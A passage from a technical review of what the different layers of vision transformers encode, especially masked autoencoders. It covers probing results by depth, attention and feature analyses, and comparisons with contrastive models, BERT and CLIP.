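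Extending the gain over the last block, $g(\ell)$, to each point $m$ inside a block gives $g(\ell,m)$. Three maxima separate the effect of depth from the effect of the point inside the block:

$$G_{\text{layer}}=\max_{\ell}\, g(\ell,\text{output}),\qquad G_{\text{module}}=\max_{m}\, g(100,m),\qquad G_{\text{joint}}=\max_{\ell,m}\, g(\ell,m)$$

On 18 image datasets, the joint search gained up to about 10 points. The activation was best in 64.8% of the model-dataset pairs, followed by the second normalisation with 9.3%.

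In an ordinary feedforward network the activation has four times as many numbers as a token, so a probe on it has four times as many weights. Width alone can't explain the result, because the first linear map has the same width and was the best layer far less often. Odonnat and colleagues suggested in the workshop paper that the wider space separates features and the nonlinear function then filters out noise, but they haven't tested this.

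Searching every point takes a lot of compute and relies on test scores, so they also tried always using the activation of the last block in vision models. This beat the last block's output in 63.7% of the pairs. The table gives average accuracy over the 18 datasets for each model at ViT-Large size (307 million parameters).

| Model | Output of last block (%) | Gain from activation of last block (points) | Gain from best point in any block (points) |
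|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 66.0 | +2.3 | +4.4 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0 | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4 | +0.7 | +1.8 |

Averaged over all the models, the fixed choice recovered 41.9% of the gain from the full search. Picking the best block but always reading its output recovered 31.9%, while picking the best block and reading its activation recovered 78.1%. So for vision models, where to read inside a block matters at least as much as which block to read. The fixed choice is not fully independent of the test data, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the activation after seeing the same results.

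These gains also weaken the idea that intermediate layers are useful because of autoregressive training. AIMv2 has an autoregressive objective, but it gained less from the search than the supervised ViT and DINOv2. The gains were smaller in models that had processed more image tokens during pretraining, and model size made no significant difference. Odonnat and colleagues describe these patterns as observational, since the models also differ in objective and data.

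### Harder datasets and larger gains

Odonnat and colleagues define a dataset's transfer difficulty as the average error of the ordinary last-block probe across their 15 models. The gain from the joint search rises with this difficulty (rank correlation 0.87). For DINOv2, the gain was 0.1 points on flowers and 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of quick hand drawings.

This correlation is partly arithmetic, because the baseline's error limits how much another layer can gain. DINOv2 already classifies 99.6% of the flowers correctly, which leaves at most 0.4 points to gain, compared with 40 points on the drawings. A measure of difficulty that didn't use the baseline's own error would be more convincing. However, the corruption experiment also supports the link, as does the fixed choice, which improved on the usual probe in 25 of 28 tests on two collections of datasets built around distribution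 shift.

Pooling also affects these results. In the workshop paper, which used the class token of a ViT-Base, the activation's best score on CIFAR-10 was 85.3%, compared with 92.1% for the block output. In the later study, which averaged patch tokens, the last activation of the larger supervised ViT scored 0.8 points higher than the block output on the same dataset. The two models differ in size, but the reversal is a reason not to recommend one point inside the block for every kind of pooling.

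The other 54,000 probes tested nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families on 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. The best depth was about 60% overall, ranging from about 50% for Llama3 and Gemma3 to about 70% for Qwen3. The best point within a block was usually the second normalisation. Reading it at 60% depth in every model raised accuracy by 2.4 points on average and recovered 86.0% of the gain from a full search. Reading the block's output at that depth raised it much less on average, and lowered it by 1.1 points for the smallest Llama3. In all but one case, changing the block helped language models more than changing the point inside the last block, while the vision models showed the reverse.

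### Learning weights over all the layers

A probe can also read every block, which avoids having to choose one. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (January 2026), Laure Ciernik and colleagues take two vectors from each block, the class token and the average of the patch tokens. An attentive probe then learns weights over these vectors instead of over patches. On a ViT-Base, this probe reads 24 vectors, compared with 197 for a probe on every token of the last block.

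Ciernik and colleagues tested the method on nine models (three sizes each of DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised ViT) and 20 datasets. It beat a linear probe on the last class token by 5.5 points on average. The same kind of probe gained only 1.8 points when restricted to the two vectors of the last block, so most of the improvement came from the added blocks. The 27-point gain on photographs of house numbers accounts for a quarter of the total gain. The probe put most weight on late blocks for photographs like those in the pretraining data, and gave more weight to intermediate blocks for satellite images and facial expressions.

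An attentive probe that read all the tokens of the last block did almost as well, with an average gain of 5.3 points. It did better on car models, aircraft and traffic signs, where small details matter, but worse than the plain linear probe on a few datasets. Combining tokens within one layer therefore recovers partly different information from combining layers.

The main comparison has no masked model, but the appendix covers the ViT-Base and ViT-Large MAEs. A probe that read all the blocks was 22.4 and 24.7 points more accurate, respectively, than a linear probe on the average patch token of the last block. Much of this gain comes from the weak baseline, since a plain average works poorly for an MAE, and the new probe has millions of parameters. For both MAEs, a probe that read every patch of the last block did better overall than one that read summaries of all the blocks. Pooling therefore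 mattered more than access to other blocks, which fits the explanation of the conflict over the ViT-Large.

The fusion probe gave almost no weight to the MAE's class tokens and concentrated on the average patch tokens of later blocks, which is consistent with a peak at the last block or a few blocks before it. Ciernik and colleagues also probed each block of the ViT-Base MAE with linear and attentive probes on four datasets, but they plot the curves without listing the values. A single probe that read all the tokens of blocks 3, 6, 9 and 12 beat both the last-block probe and the fusion of summaries, and the improvement for the MAE was large. The earlier blocks must therefore hold something useful that the last one lacks.

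A layer can also be useful as a training target without being the best one to probe. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Lowe and colleagues trained small I-JEPA-style networks to predict the outputs of different teacher blocks. For a ViT-S, block 6 of 12 was the worst target by itself but the best to combine with the final block. They suggest that a middle block adds the most because its features are the least similar to the final block's.

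### A test that would settle the matter

Distribution shift can't be the main reason for the late-layer decline in MAEs, because k-NN accuracy falls even on ImageNet, the dataset they were trained on. It may still contribute, which would explain why Pixio, trained on web images, peaks relatively earlier than the ViT-Huge MAE in k-NN tests on ImageNet, though the two encoders differ in many other ways.

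Most of the missing evidence could be gathered without pretraining new models. The released ViT-Base, ViT-Large and ViT-Huge MAEs have 68 blocks between them. Testing each block with k-NN on the class token, linear probes on the class token and on the patch average, and an attentive probe would take 272 tests per dataset. Ten datasets, from ImageNet to medical scans, would bring the total to 2,720, about 2% of the number that Odonnat and colleagues ran. Researchers should choose the best block on one set of images and score it on another, so that chance doesn't produce a peak.

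If the choice of probe explains the conflict, accuracy on ImageNet should rise through the last block of the ViT-Large with an attentive probe but fall with k-NN. If distribution shift matters, the best block should be earlier for datasets less like ImageNet, whichever probe is used. Probing the activation as well would show whether Odonnat and colleagues' advice applies to MAEs.

Testing the decoder's role does require new training, using the experiment outlined above, which varies only the number of decoder blocks. Bisulco and colleagues varied the depth of both encoder and decoder and found that larger encoders kept improving in a linear probe, but they compared whole encoders, so their result doesn't show which block is best. Repeating the decoder experiment with several encoder sizes and on datasets unlike ImageNet would show whether any effect of a deeper decoder on the best block's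 position holds more generally.

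## What kind of information each depth holds

A probe score at each block shows where a task is easiest, but not what the features there represent. Several research teams have studied this more directly by tracking attention, spatial detail, groups of patches, class structure and geometry through the network. They disagree about whether the patches in an MAE attend to the whole image or mainly to their surroundings.

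### Two ways to measure attention

Attention distance is the average distance in pixels between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. If patch $q$ gives a share $\pi(k\mid q)$ of its attention to patch $k$, and $p_q$ and $p_k$ are their positions,

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{k} \pi(k\mid q)\,\lVert p_q - p_k\rVert$$

On a 224 × 224 image, a head in which each patch attends equally to its eight neighbours has a mean attention distance of about 19 pixels. If every patch attends only to the centre of the image, the distance is about 86. Attention spread evenly over all the patches gives about 117, so a value near 117 doesn't mean the head attends selectively to useful distant patches.

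Distance also misses whether different patches attend to different things. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, measured this with normalised mutual information (NMI). They treat the query patch $q$ as drawn at random, so that $p(q,k) = \pi(k\mid q)/N$, and compute

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the query patch and the patch it attends to, and $H$ is entropy. NMI is 0 if every patch has the same attention map, 1 if every patch attends only to itself, and 0.5 if each patch attends evenly to its own row of 14 patches. Because NMI is 0 both when all patches attend to one object and when all patches attend evenly to everything, distance and NMI need to be read together.

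### SimMIM against MoCo v3

Park and colleagues mainly compared two ViT-B/16 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, SimMIM and the contrastive MoCo v3. In the later blocks, MoCo v3's attention reaches much further than SimMIM's and its NMI is much lower, because its attention maps trace nearly the same object outline for every query patch and head. In SimMIM, each patch attends to nearby patches that resemble it. One or two early MoCo v3 blocks are exceptions. In the third block, a few heads attend locally and have an NMI close to 1.

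This uniformity carries over into the features. In the late blocks, MoCo v3's outputs are more similar than SimMIM's across heads, across patches, and before and after each attention step. Going from ViT-Small to ViT-Base, which adds heads, makes SimMIM's heads more diverse but hardly changes MoCo v3's. Going from ViT-Base to ViT-Large mostly adds redundant blocks to MoCo v3. Park and colleagues use this to explain why contrastive training benefits less from larger networks after fine-tuning. They also restricted MoCo v3's attention to a window around each patch. Smaller windows lowered its linear-probe accuracy and raised its accuracy after fine-tuning, as expected if local attention is a cause of SimMIM's profile.

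MoCo v3's attention adds almost the same vector to each of an image's 196 patch tokens, so the tokens move together without spreading out. Tokens from different images move apart. This makes images easy to separate with a linear probe but leaves the patches within each image hard to tell apart. SimMIM's attention moves each token differently, so the tokens of one image spread out while those of different images stay mixed. Park and colleagues confirmed this on the ImageNet validation set by measuring the singular values of the tokens within each image and of the image averages.

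### Fine detail and texture

Each feature dimension takes one value per patch, so it forms a small 14 × 14 picture. Park and colleagues took the Fourier transform $F$ of these pictures and compared the strength of the highest and lowest frequencies:

$$\Delta = \log|F_{\text{highest}}| - \log|F_{\text{lowest}}|$$

High frequencies are much stronger in SimMIM than in MoCo v3. The highest frequency on this grid alternates between neighbouring patches, so its period is 32 pixels. The measure therefore captures how sharply adjacent patches differ, not texture finer than a patch.

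Two tests measure reliance on texture more directly. Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs in which an algorithm has replaced the textures but kept the shapes. With linear probes, MoCo v3 relied on shape more than SimMIM did, and even more than a network trained on labels. In the other test, Park and colleagues added random noise within a narrow band of frequencies. High-frequency noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo v3's. Fine-tuning on labels shrank the differences between SimMIM and MoCo v3 in both tests but didn't remove them.

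The more recent *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) tested an actual MAE, a fine-tuned ViT-Base, on images blurred to remove fine detail. On ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell only from 89.8% at the mildest blur to 80.8% at the strongest. But noise reduced accuracy more steeply than most other kinds of damage tested, and the network did poorly on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions that change texture. The two studies are compatible despite the small effect of blur, because a network can tolerate missing fine detail and still make errors when false detail is added. Fine-tuning probably also made the network more tolerant of blur, since it reduced the reliance on texture in SimMIM.

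### Does attention in an MAE start out global?

Shrivastava and colleagues also measured attention distance in the pretrained MAE, with no patches hidden. Every head in all twelve blocks averaged roughly 80 to 120 pixels, and on photographs from another dataset the values exceeded 110. They contrast this with Dosovitskiy and colleagues' vision transformer, in which attention widens with depth. They think the MAE attends globally from the first block because hiding 75% of the patches during pretraining left it too few neighbours to rely on.

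Park and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about masked image modelling. Their main experiments used SimMIM, but an appendix adds BEiT and the MAE, which also have lower attention distances than three networks trained by matching views.

| Study | Masked model | Compared with | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | SimMIM, with BEiT and MAE in an appendix | MoCo v3, a SimCLR variant, DINO | attention is local, most clearly in late blocks |
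| Shrivastava and colleagues | MAE | supervised ViT | attention is global in every block |

Much of the conflict comes from the baselines. An MAE's early blocks can attend more widely than those of a supervised network, while its late blocks attend more narrowly than those of a contrastive network. Shrivastava and colleagues also took their supervised curve from the original vision transformer paper without remeasuring it, so the networks they compare differ in training images and possibly in size. SimMIM's encoder, unlike an MAE's, processes mask tokens and predicts the pixels itself.

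If an MAE's heads already have an average attention distance of 80 to 120 pixels, a contrastive network's can't be much higher, since uniform attention gives only 117. Either the contrastive networks' late blocks are close to 117 pixels, or the two groups' numbers aren't on the same scale.

Attention distance is also weaker evidence of global understanding than it appears. A head that gives a third of its attention to the query patch and spreads the rest evenly would have an attention distance of 78 pixels. Nearly the whole range that Shrivastava and colleagues report could therefore come from heads that barely distinguish one patch from another. Shin and colleagues found evidence of such heads in the early blocks. In a ViT-Base MAE trained for 400 epochs, NMI was extremely low up to about the fourth block, and attention distance was highest in the second-last block.

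Most likely, early MAE blocks mix in a broad average of the image, and attention in later blocks depends on the patch. This fits the finding that class structure appears late. Measuring the distance, NMI and entropy of attention on the same released weights would check this with little compute.

There is also reason to doubt the explanation based on heavy masking. Bisulco and colleagues trained small MAEs on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly each input pixel affects a given output pixel. With larger patches, each output pixel depended on a wider area of the input, while the masking ratio had a much weaker effect than in their linear model. The area also grew during training, from the pixel's immediate surroundings to distant regions, and its shape depended on the image. For a background pixel, for instance, it covered similar-looking parts of the background.

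### Groups of similar patches

Shin and colleagues found that an MAE's final patch tokens form groups by colour and texture. To quantify this, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of patches in an image and took the variance of these similarities. The variance is low if all patches are alike, and high if the image splits into clear groups. It was 0.075 for the MAE's encoder, 0.012 for a supervised ViT and 0.003 for MoCo.

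The groups form early in training. Shin and colleagues used the final layer to split each image's patches into the two most distinct groups, then compared the average similarity within groups to the average similarity between them. The gap was clear from the first epochs and widened as training went on. They also compared each encoder block's patch similarity matrix during training to its matrix at the end. In every block, the difference dropped quickly in the early epochs and then levelled off.

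After about 50 of the 400 epochs, the decoder began to draw more on its mask tokens than on the visible tokens when building its output. Shin and colleagues interpret this as the point where the mask tokens have collected enough information about the image from the encoder to be worth attending to. From then on, they used the MAE's own patch groups to choose what to hide, masking the group that seemed to contain the main object except for a few patches left as hints. This raised linear-probe accuracy at 400 epochs from 61.4% to 62.9%. Without the hints, accuracy fell to 52.3%, presumably because nothing visible remained from which to rebuild the object.

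This procedure also allows a rough comparison between depths. Accuracy was 62.3% with groups from block 3, 62.4% with block 7 and 62.9% with block 11. This small gain may understate the difference, because the program ranks patches by their similarity to the chosen group, which corrects many bad splits. The difference is clearer in the example images, where the early blocks more often mix the object with its background. In one picture of a lizard among plants, the split at block 7 separated out the plants and missed the lizard, whose pattern resembled theirs.

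There is a theoretical reason to expect such groups. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) models an image as a set of areas, each filled with its own feature. One area is large, like the lawn in a photograph of a dog, and the others are small. Of the image's $P$ patches, about $P^{\kappa_c}$ are in the large area and about $P^{\kappa_s}$ are in each small one, where $\kappa_c$ is at least slightly above one half and $\kappa_s$ is at most one half. The network is a single attention head trained by gradient descent, with its weights starting at zero.

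To fill in a missing patch, the head needs to copy from visible patches in the same area. Huang and colleagues prove that it learns to do this wherever the patch lies. Contrastive training only needs a feature that survives in both views of an image, and the feature of the largest area is the easiest to find. At the end of training, a patch $p$ satisfies

$$\text{masked: } \big(1-A_{p\to \text{own area}}\big)^2 \le O(\epsilon), \qquad \text{contrastive: } 1 - A_{p\to\text{largest area}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{poly}(P)}$$

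where $A$ is the share of attention that goes to visible patches in the named area and $\epsilon$ is the remaining excess loss. The contrastive result holds even when the large area is only slightly dominant. The order of learning depends on the information gap,

$$\Delta_{\text{info}} = (1-\kappa_s) - 2(1-\kappa_c)$$

which is positive when the large area strongly outweighs the small ones. In that case, hidden patches in small areas first have to learn not to attend to the large area, and only then learn to attend to their own. When the gap is negative, attention to the right area grows from the start.

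The result matches the maps of Park and colleagues well, but it describes an MAE's encoder only loosely. In the theorem, hidden patches enter the network as blank tokens and attend to the visible ones, which happens in SimMIM's encoder and an MAE's decoder but not in an MAE's encoder. The theorem also covers only a one-layer network, so it can't account for changes with depth. Still, Huang and colleagues found that in the last block of real networks, attention differed more between patches in the masked model than in MoCo, DINO or a supervised ViT.

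### When classes separate

In the ViT-Base MAE, class structure becomes visible around block 9 or 10 of 12. Shrivastava and colleagues took 100 images from ten ImageNet classes, including balloons, mosques, speedboats and several dog breeds. They plotted each block's tokens in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. The classes overlap in the early blocks, but at that point they form clusters that then separate further, both for the class token and for the average patch token. Individual patch tokens also cluster by class, which suggests that by then each patch carries information about the whole image.

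A t-SNE plot of 100 points is weak evidence by itself, so they added a geometric test. For each class they stacked the patch tokens of 50 images and kept the few directions along which these vary most. Two classes then give two subspaces, $S_A$ and $S_B$, and the smallest angle between them satisfies

$$\cos\theta_1 = \max_{u\in S_A,\; v\in S_B} u^\top v, \qquad \lVert u\rVert=\lVert v\rVert=1$$

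An angle of zero means the two classes share a direction. Across all pairs of classes, the angles are small in the early blocks and grow steadily with depth.

The trend is probably real, but the angle is an imperfect measure of it. Shrivastava and colleagues decomposed the tokens as they were, so one large component common to all patches would keep the angle small whatever else the tokens contained. They also found that the singular values grow with depth, which they interpret as the encoder selecting more meaningful directions. A simpler explanation may be that tokens get longer as blocks add to them through residual connections. The study also includes no other pretrained network for comparison, so it can't show whether an MAE separates classes well or badly for its depth.

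Shekhar and colleagues compared an MAE with MoCo v3 by running k-NN on every block of a ViT-Base. The MAE's accuracy falls behind MoCo v3's after the third block. Most of the difference in the late blocks is in the class token, which gathers class information in MoCo v3's last blocks but not in the MAE's. The two networks are much closer when k-NN uses the average of the patches. Class separation therefore grows more slowly in the MAE than under contrastive training, and in larger MAEs k-NN accuracy declines again over the last blocks.

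Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the final features depend little on which patches are masked. They drew 100 random masks for a single image and encoded the visible patches each time. The average of the patch tokens pointed in almost the same direction every time, and in one example its length stayed between 92.4 and 95.4. Different images gave different directions and lengths. This is direct evidence for the idea, from Qi Zhang and colleagues' theory, that masked training in effect matches views of one image that have different patches hidden.

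The stability has limits. In the fine-tuned network, covering the most attended patches gradually lowered the similarity to the original features, to 0.80 with 70% covered and 0.67 with 90% covered. Accuracy held up until about 60% of patches were covered, and was still 60.8% with 90% covered. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that heads in the deeper blocks lost most of their usual strong features once more than 50–60% of patches were covered, while heads in the shallow blocks shared more strong features across clean images to begin with.

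### How layers correspond between networks

A different approach is to ask which blocks of two networks resemble each other. Shekhar and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers by whether they treat the same pairs of images as similar. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' features for the same images, one image per row, with the average subtracted from every column. The linear version is

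$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

It is 1 if the layers agree up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if there is no linear relationship between them. The two layers don't need the same width, so it can also compare a transformer with a convolutional network.

Each block of MoCo v3 resembles the same block of DINO, except in the last three. The MAE is quite unlike either of them. To the extent that it resembles them, its first quarter corresponds to their first half, and its remaining three quarters to their second half. Within a block, the feedforward layers are the most alike across models and the attention and normalisation layers the least, which fits the differences in attention maps. Training objective mattered more than architecture, since a transformer and a convolutional network trained by matching views resembled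 each other more than two transformers trained with different objectives.

Shekhar and colleagues also looked for information that an MAE keeps and contrastive training discards. They trained an image generator to draw pictures using only a frozen network's final features. From MAE features, the generator always drew the object facing the same way as in the original. From DINO or MoCo v3 features, it drew the object facing either way, because those networks are trained on flipped views. An ImageNet label doesn't depend on which way a dog is facing, so the extra information only makes linear probing harder. It may help when position matters, though. The table shows object detection on COCO with frozen ViT-Base encoders, scored by average precision.

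| Frozen encoder | All objects | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 30.3 | 18.7 | 39.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 40.2 |
| DINO, without small crops | 30.0 | 17.6 | 40.8 |

The MAE is best on small objects and slightly worse on large ones, which would fit with its late blocks attending locally. DINO with its usual training, which also matches small crops with large ones, beats the MAE overall. Adding features from earlier blocks improved detection for all the networks, but it improved ImageNet classification only for the MAE.

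### The reversal in the last blocks

Several of SimMIM's trends reverse near the end of the network. Before that, its attention spreads the tokens of an image apart and amplifies high frequencies. Park and colleagues found that the last four blocks weaken high frequencies, and that a few late blocks also pull the tokens closer together, although attention there is still local. Linear-probe accuracy drops there too. SimMIM's probe accuracy is higher than MoCo v3's in the early blocks but lower in later ones, and it never reaches MoCo v3's best.

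Park and colleagues think that SimMIM's late blocks act as a decoder, as the late blocks of MAEs are also thought to do. They therefore looked at the MAE, which has a separate decoder. In the MAE's encoder, only the last block weakens high frequencies, while the decoder emphasises low ones, consistent with its blurry reconstructions. The MAE's NMI is lower than SimMIM's in the late encoder blocks and higher in the decoder. The separate decoder therefore seems to do most, though not quite all, of what SimMIM's last blocks do. This comparison used a ViT-Base, where k-NN accuracy also declines least, and repeating it on the ViT-Huge would be more informative.

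Park and colleagues reset some pretrained blocks before fine-tuning on labels to see how much each part of the network contributes. Resetting the first few blocks hurt SimMIM much more than MoCo v3, while resetting late blocks hurt SimMIM little. They ran the experiment once, but the result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a small MAE gets most of its advantage on ImageNet from its first few blocks.

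If masked training mainly shapes the early blocks and contrastive training the late ones, combining them should help. Park and colleagues trained a network on the weighted sum

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SimMIM}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{MoCo}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the combined network's early blocks resembled SimMIM's, with strong high frequencies and attention that varied from patch to patch. Its late blocks resembled MoCo v3's, although training did not specify which blocks each objective should shape. The combined network scored 68.8% on iNaturalist 2018, against 62.1% for SimMIM and 66.2% for MoCo v3. On ADE20K segmentation it scored 42.2 mIoU, against 35.4 for SimMIM and 39.7 for MoCo v3.

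### Distance and surfaces

Depth estimation tests geometry instead of category. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trained three depth probes on frozen ViT-Large encoders, using NYUv2. The linear probe and the small feedforward network treat each patch separately, while the DPT head combines information across patches. The scores are the percentage of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one.

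| Encoder | Linear probe (%) | Feedforward probe (%) | DPT head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| iBOT | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 60.3 | 63.9 | 70.2 |

The MAE gains the most from the stronger probes, and most of its gain comes from combining patches. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MAE spreads geometric information over many patches. That probably explains only a small part of DINOv2's lead. The lead is 31 points with the linear probe and 25 with the DPT head, so about four fifths of it does not depend on how the probe reads the features, at least among these three probes.

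DINOv2's larger training set could explain some of this, but not the MAE's deficit against other encoders. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) reports the same metric for ViT-Base encoders trained only on ImageNet. The MAE reached 67.9%, DINO 80.4% and iBOT 83.9%. On NAVI, a set of object photographs, the MAE was further behind, at 36.3% against 56.6% for DINO. Pixio's strong depth results show that predicting pixels doesn't in itself cause this weakness.

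Zhou and colleagues also examined which directions in feature space the linear probe uses. They decomposed its weights as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, projected the features onto the first $k$ columns of $V$, and ran the same probe again without retraining:

$$\tilde Z_k = Z\,V_k V_k^\top$$

The MAE kept over 98% of its score with 32 directions, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. Needing fewer directions isn't an advantage here, because the MAE has less depth information to lose. The MAE's predicted depth maps are coarse, and even rough object boundaries appear only with 64 directions or more.

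The probe reads four blocks at once, so its weights also show where the useful information lies. The weights concentrate on particular intermediate blocks in DINOv2 but are spread almost evenly over all four in the MAE and iBOT. Zhou and colleagues found that geometric information peaks in DINOv2's intermediate blocks, then weakens towards the end as features useful for segmentation improve. MAEs show no such trade-off, and in both of the released MAEs that Yang and colleagues tested, depth estimation and segmentation worked best at the same block.

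### Which patches belong to the same object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested every block for whether two patches belong to the same object. Their probe takes two patch tokens $x$ and $y$ and computes

$$\sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes the result to a probability and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices with few rows. $W_2$ equals $W_1$ except that some of its rows have their signs flipped, which makes the answer the same in either order. On DINOv2, this beat a probe that first assigned each patch to an object class and then compared the classes. It can separate two identical cars, for example, which a comparison of classes cannot.

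Most pairs of patches in the ADE20K test images belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

| ViT-Large encoder | Best accuracy (%) | Relative depth of best block |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 78% |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 84.2 | 39% |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 65% |
| MAE | 76.3 | 13% |

The MAE beats the trivial answer by only 3.7 points, and its best block is about the fourth of 24. After that, the probe becomes less accurate at identifying which patches belong together, even though classes become easier to separate. This need not conflict with the clear groups that Shin and colleagues found in the final block, because patches with similar texture don't always form one object. A person's shirt and trousers belong to one object and look different, while two neighbouring chairs may look identical.

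The test setup may partly explain the MAE's score. Li and colleagues resized the images so that every encoder processed the same grid of patches as DINOv2. Yamada and Tsai found that an MAE's segmentation scores fell sharply on images larger than those it was trained on, and something similar could have happened here.

Patch position may also explain the early peak, and nobody has ruled this out. Nearby patches usually belong to the same object, so a probe that could read only patch positions would beat the trivial baseline. Position embeddings are added before the first block, and an MAE's early blocks have had the least opportunity to mix them with other information. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) applies the same kind of probe to DINOv2 and DINOv3 and separates the effects of distance and object size, but doesn't include an MAE. For an MAE, the simplest control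 would be to train the probe on the position embeddings alone. If it also reached about 76%, the probe's accuracy at the fourth block would not be evidence that the block encodes anything about objects beyond patch position.

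## Comparison with models trained on language

Researchers compare MAEs with two kinds of network that learn from language. BERT and its relatives train only on text. Comparing an MAE with BERT can show whether masked prediction builds similar layers from words and from pixels. Language-supervised encoders such as CLIP learn from images and their captions. Comparing an MAE with CLIP can show what captions add if both networks trained on the same images, but they usually did not.

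### Words and pixels as targets

Kaiming He and colleagues gave three reasons why masked prediction took longer to work on images than on text. One was that convolutional networks, which dominated vision until about 2020, have no natural place for a mask token or a position embedding. The vision transformer removed that obstacle. The other two were that images and text differ in how densely they carry information and in what the network has to predict.

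Most words in a sentence carry information that the other words don't, while neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If an MAE hid only 15% of its patches, as BERT does with words, about half of the hidden patches ($0.85^4 \approx 0.52$) would still have all four neighbours visible, and only one in 2,000 would have none. The network could then fill most gaps by extending colours and edges inward. When 75% are hidden, almost a third of the hidden patches have no visible neighbour.

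The losses also measure different things. BERT gives a probability to every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the hidden one. In "the vet put the ___ back in its kennel", a few words such as "dog" and "puppy" should get most of the probability, and a network that spreads it over words for furniture and vegetables has a high loss. An MAE filling in part of the dog's flank is scored on the colours of the fur, so its loss would hardly change if the animal were a wolf.

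BERT's output stage can be a small feedforward network because the words it predicts are already abstract. An MAE predicts pixels, which are much less abstract than the features a classifier needs, so some part of the model has to convert such features into pixels. Kaiming He and colleagues argue that the decoder's design therefore helps determine how abstract the encoder's output is, and they cite the gain in linear-probe accuracy from a deeper decoder.

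Drawing prediction targets from a vocabulary doesn't by itself make them meaningful. BEiT predicts codes much as a language model predicts words, but it does no better than SimMIM in a linear probe, presumably because the codes mostly record appearance.

### What BERT's layers encode

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained small classifiers on BERT's frozen layers for eight labelling tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and matching pronouns to the nouns they refer to. The classifier first had access to the lowest layer only, and then to one more layer at a time. With $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ for the gain in score when layer $\ell$ is added, the "expected layer" of a task is

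$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" trained classifiers on BERT's layers to estimate how many layers each linguistic task needs. Parts of speech needed the fewest, followed by grammatical structure, who did what to whom, and what pronouns refer to. A few layers accounted for most of the grammatical information, while information about meaning was spread over much of the network. The order held on average but not in every sentence, and BERT's classification of an ambiguous word sometimes changed once later layers encoded the topic.

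In the two larger released MAE encoders, segmentation and depth scores peak at slightly earlier blocks than k-NN accuracy, an order loosely similar to BERT's. This is much weaker evidence than the results from BERT's eight tasks, because the gap is only as wide as the spacing between the tested blocks.

The two networks are also alike near the output. BERT's middle layers gave better text embeddings than its last one, and k-NN accuracy falls over the last blocks of large MAEs. This seems to count against the argument that words are abstract enough to need no real decoder, since BERT's last layers should then have little reason to specialise. They may have to specialise in choosing the exact hidden word among near-synonyms because BERT's output stage is so small, and that task is of little use for summarising a text. The RoBERTa decline that Alkin and colleagues found is consistent with this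 explanation. The case for using middle layers is stronger still for language models that predict the next word, where the best layer is about 60% of the way through the network.

### Do image and text models agree?

Two networks can have similar curves over depth and still encode different things. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow, they converge on one shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learned from. To test this across networks whose vectors have different lengths, the paper compares which inputs are neighbours in each network instead of comparing coordinates.

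Take $n$ images, each with a caption. For image $i$, let $N^{\text{img}}_k(i)$ be the $k$ images closest to it in the image network, and let $N^{\text{txt}}_k(i)$ be the $k$ captions closest to its own caption in the text network. The mutual k-NN score is the average overlap of the two lists:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^{\text{img}}_k(i)\cap N^{\text{txt}}_k(i)|}{k}$$

With $k = 10$, a score of 0.2 means that two of the ten neighbours match on average. On the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures that Huh and colleagues used, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

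"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared every layer of an image network with every layer of a text network and kept the highest similarity score. Stronger language models had higher scores, up to 0.16. CLIP scored higher than encoders trained without text, and fine-tuning it on ImageNet labels lowered its score. The test included MAEs but probably puts them at a disadvantage, because it represents each image by the class token.

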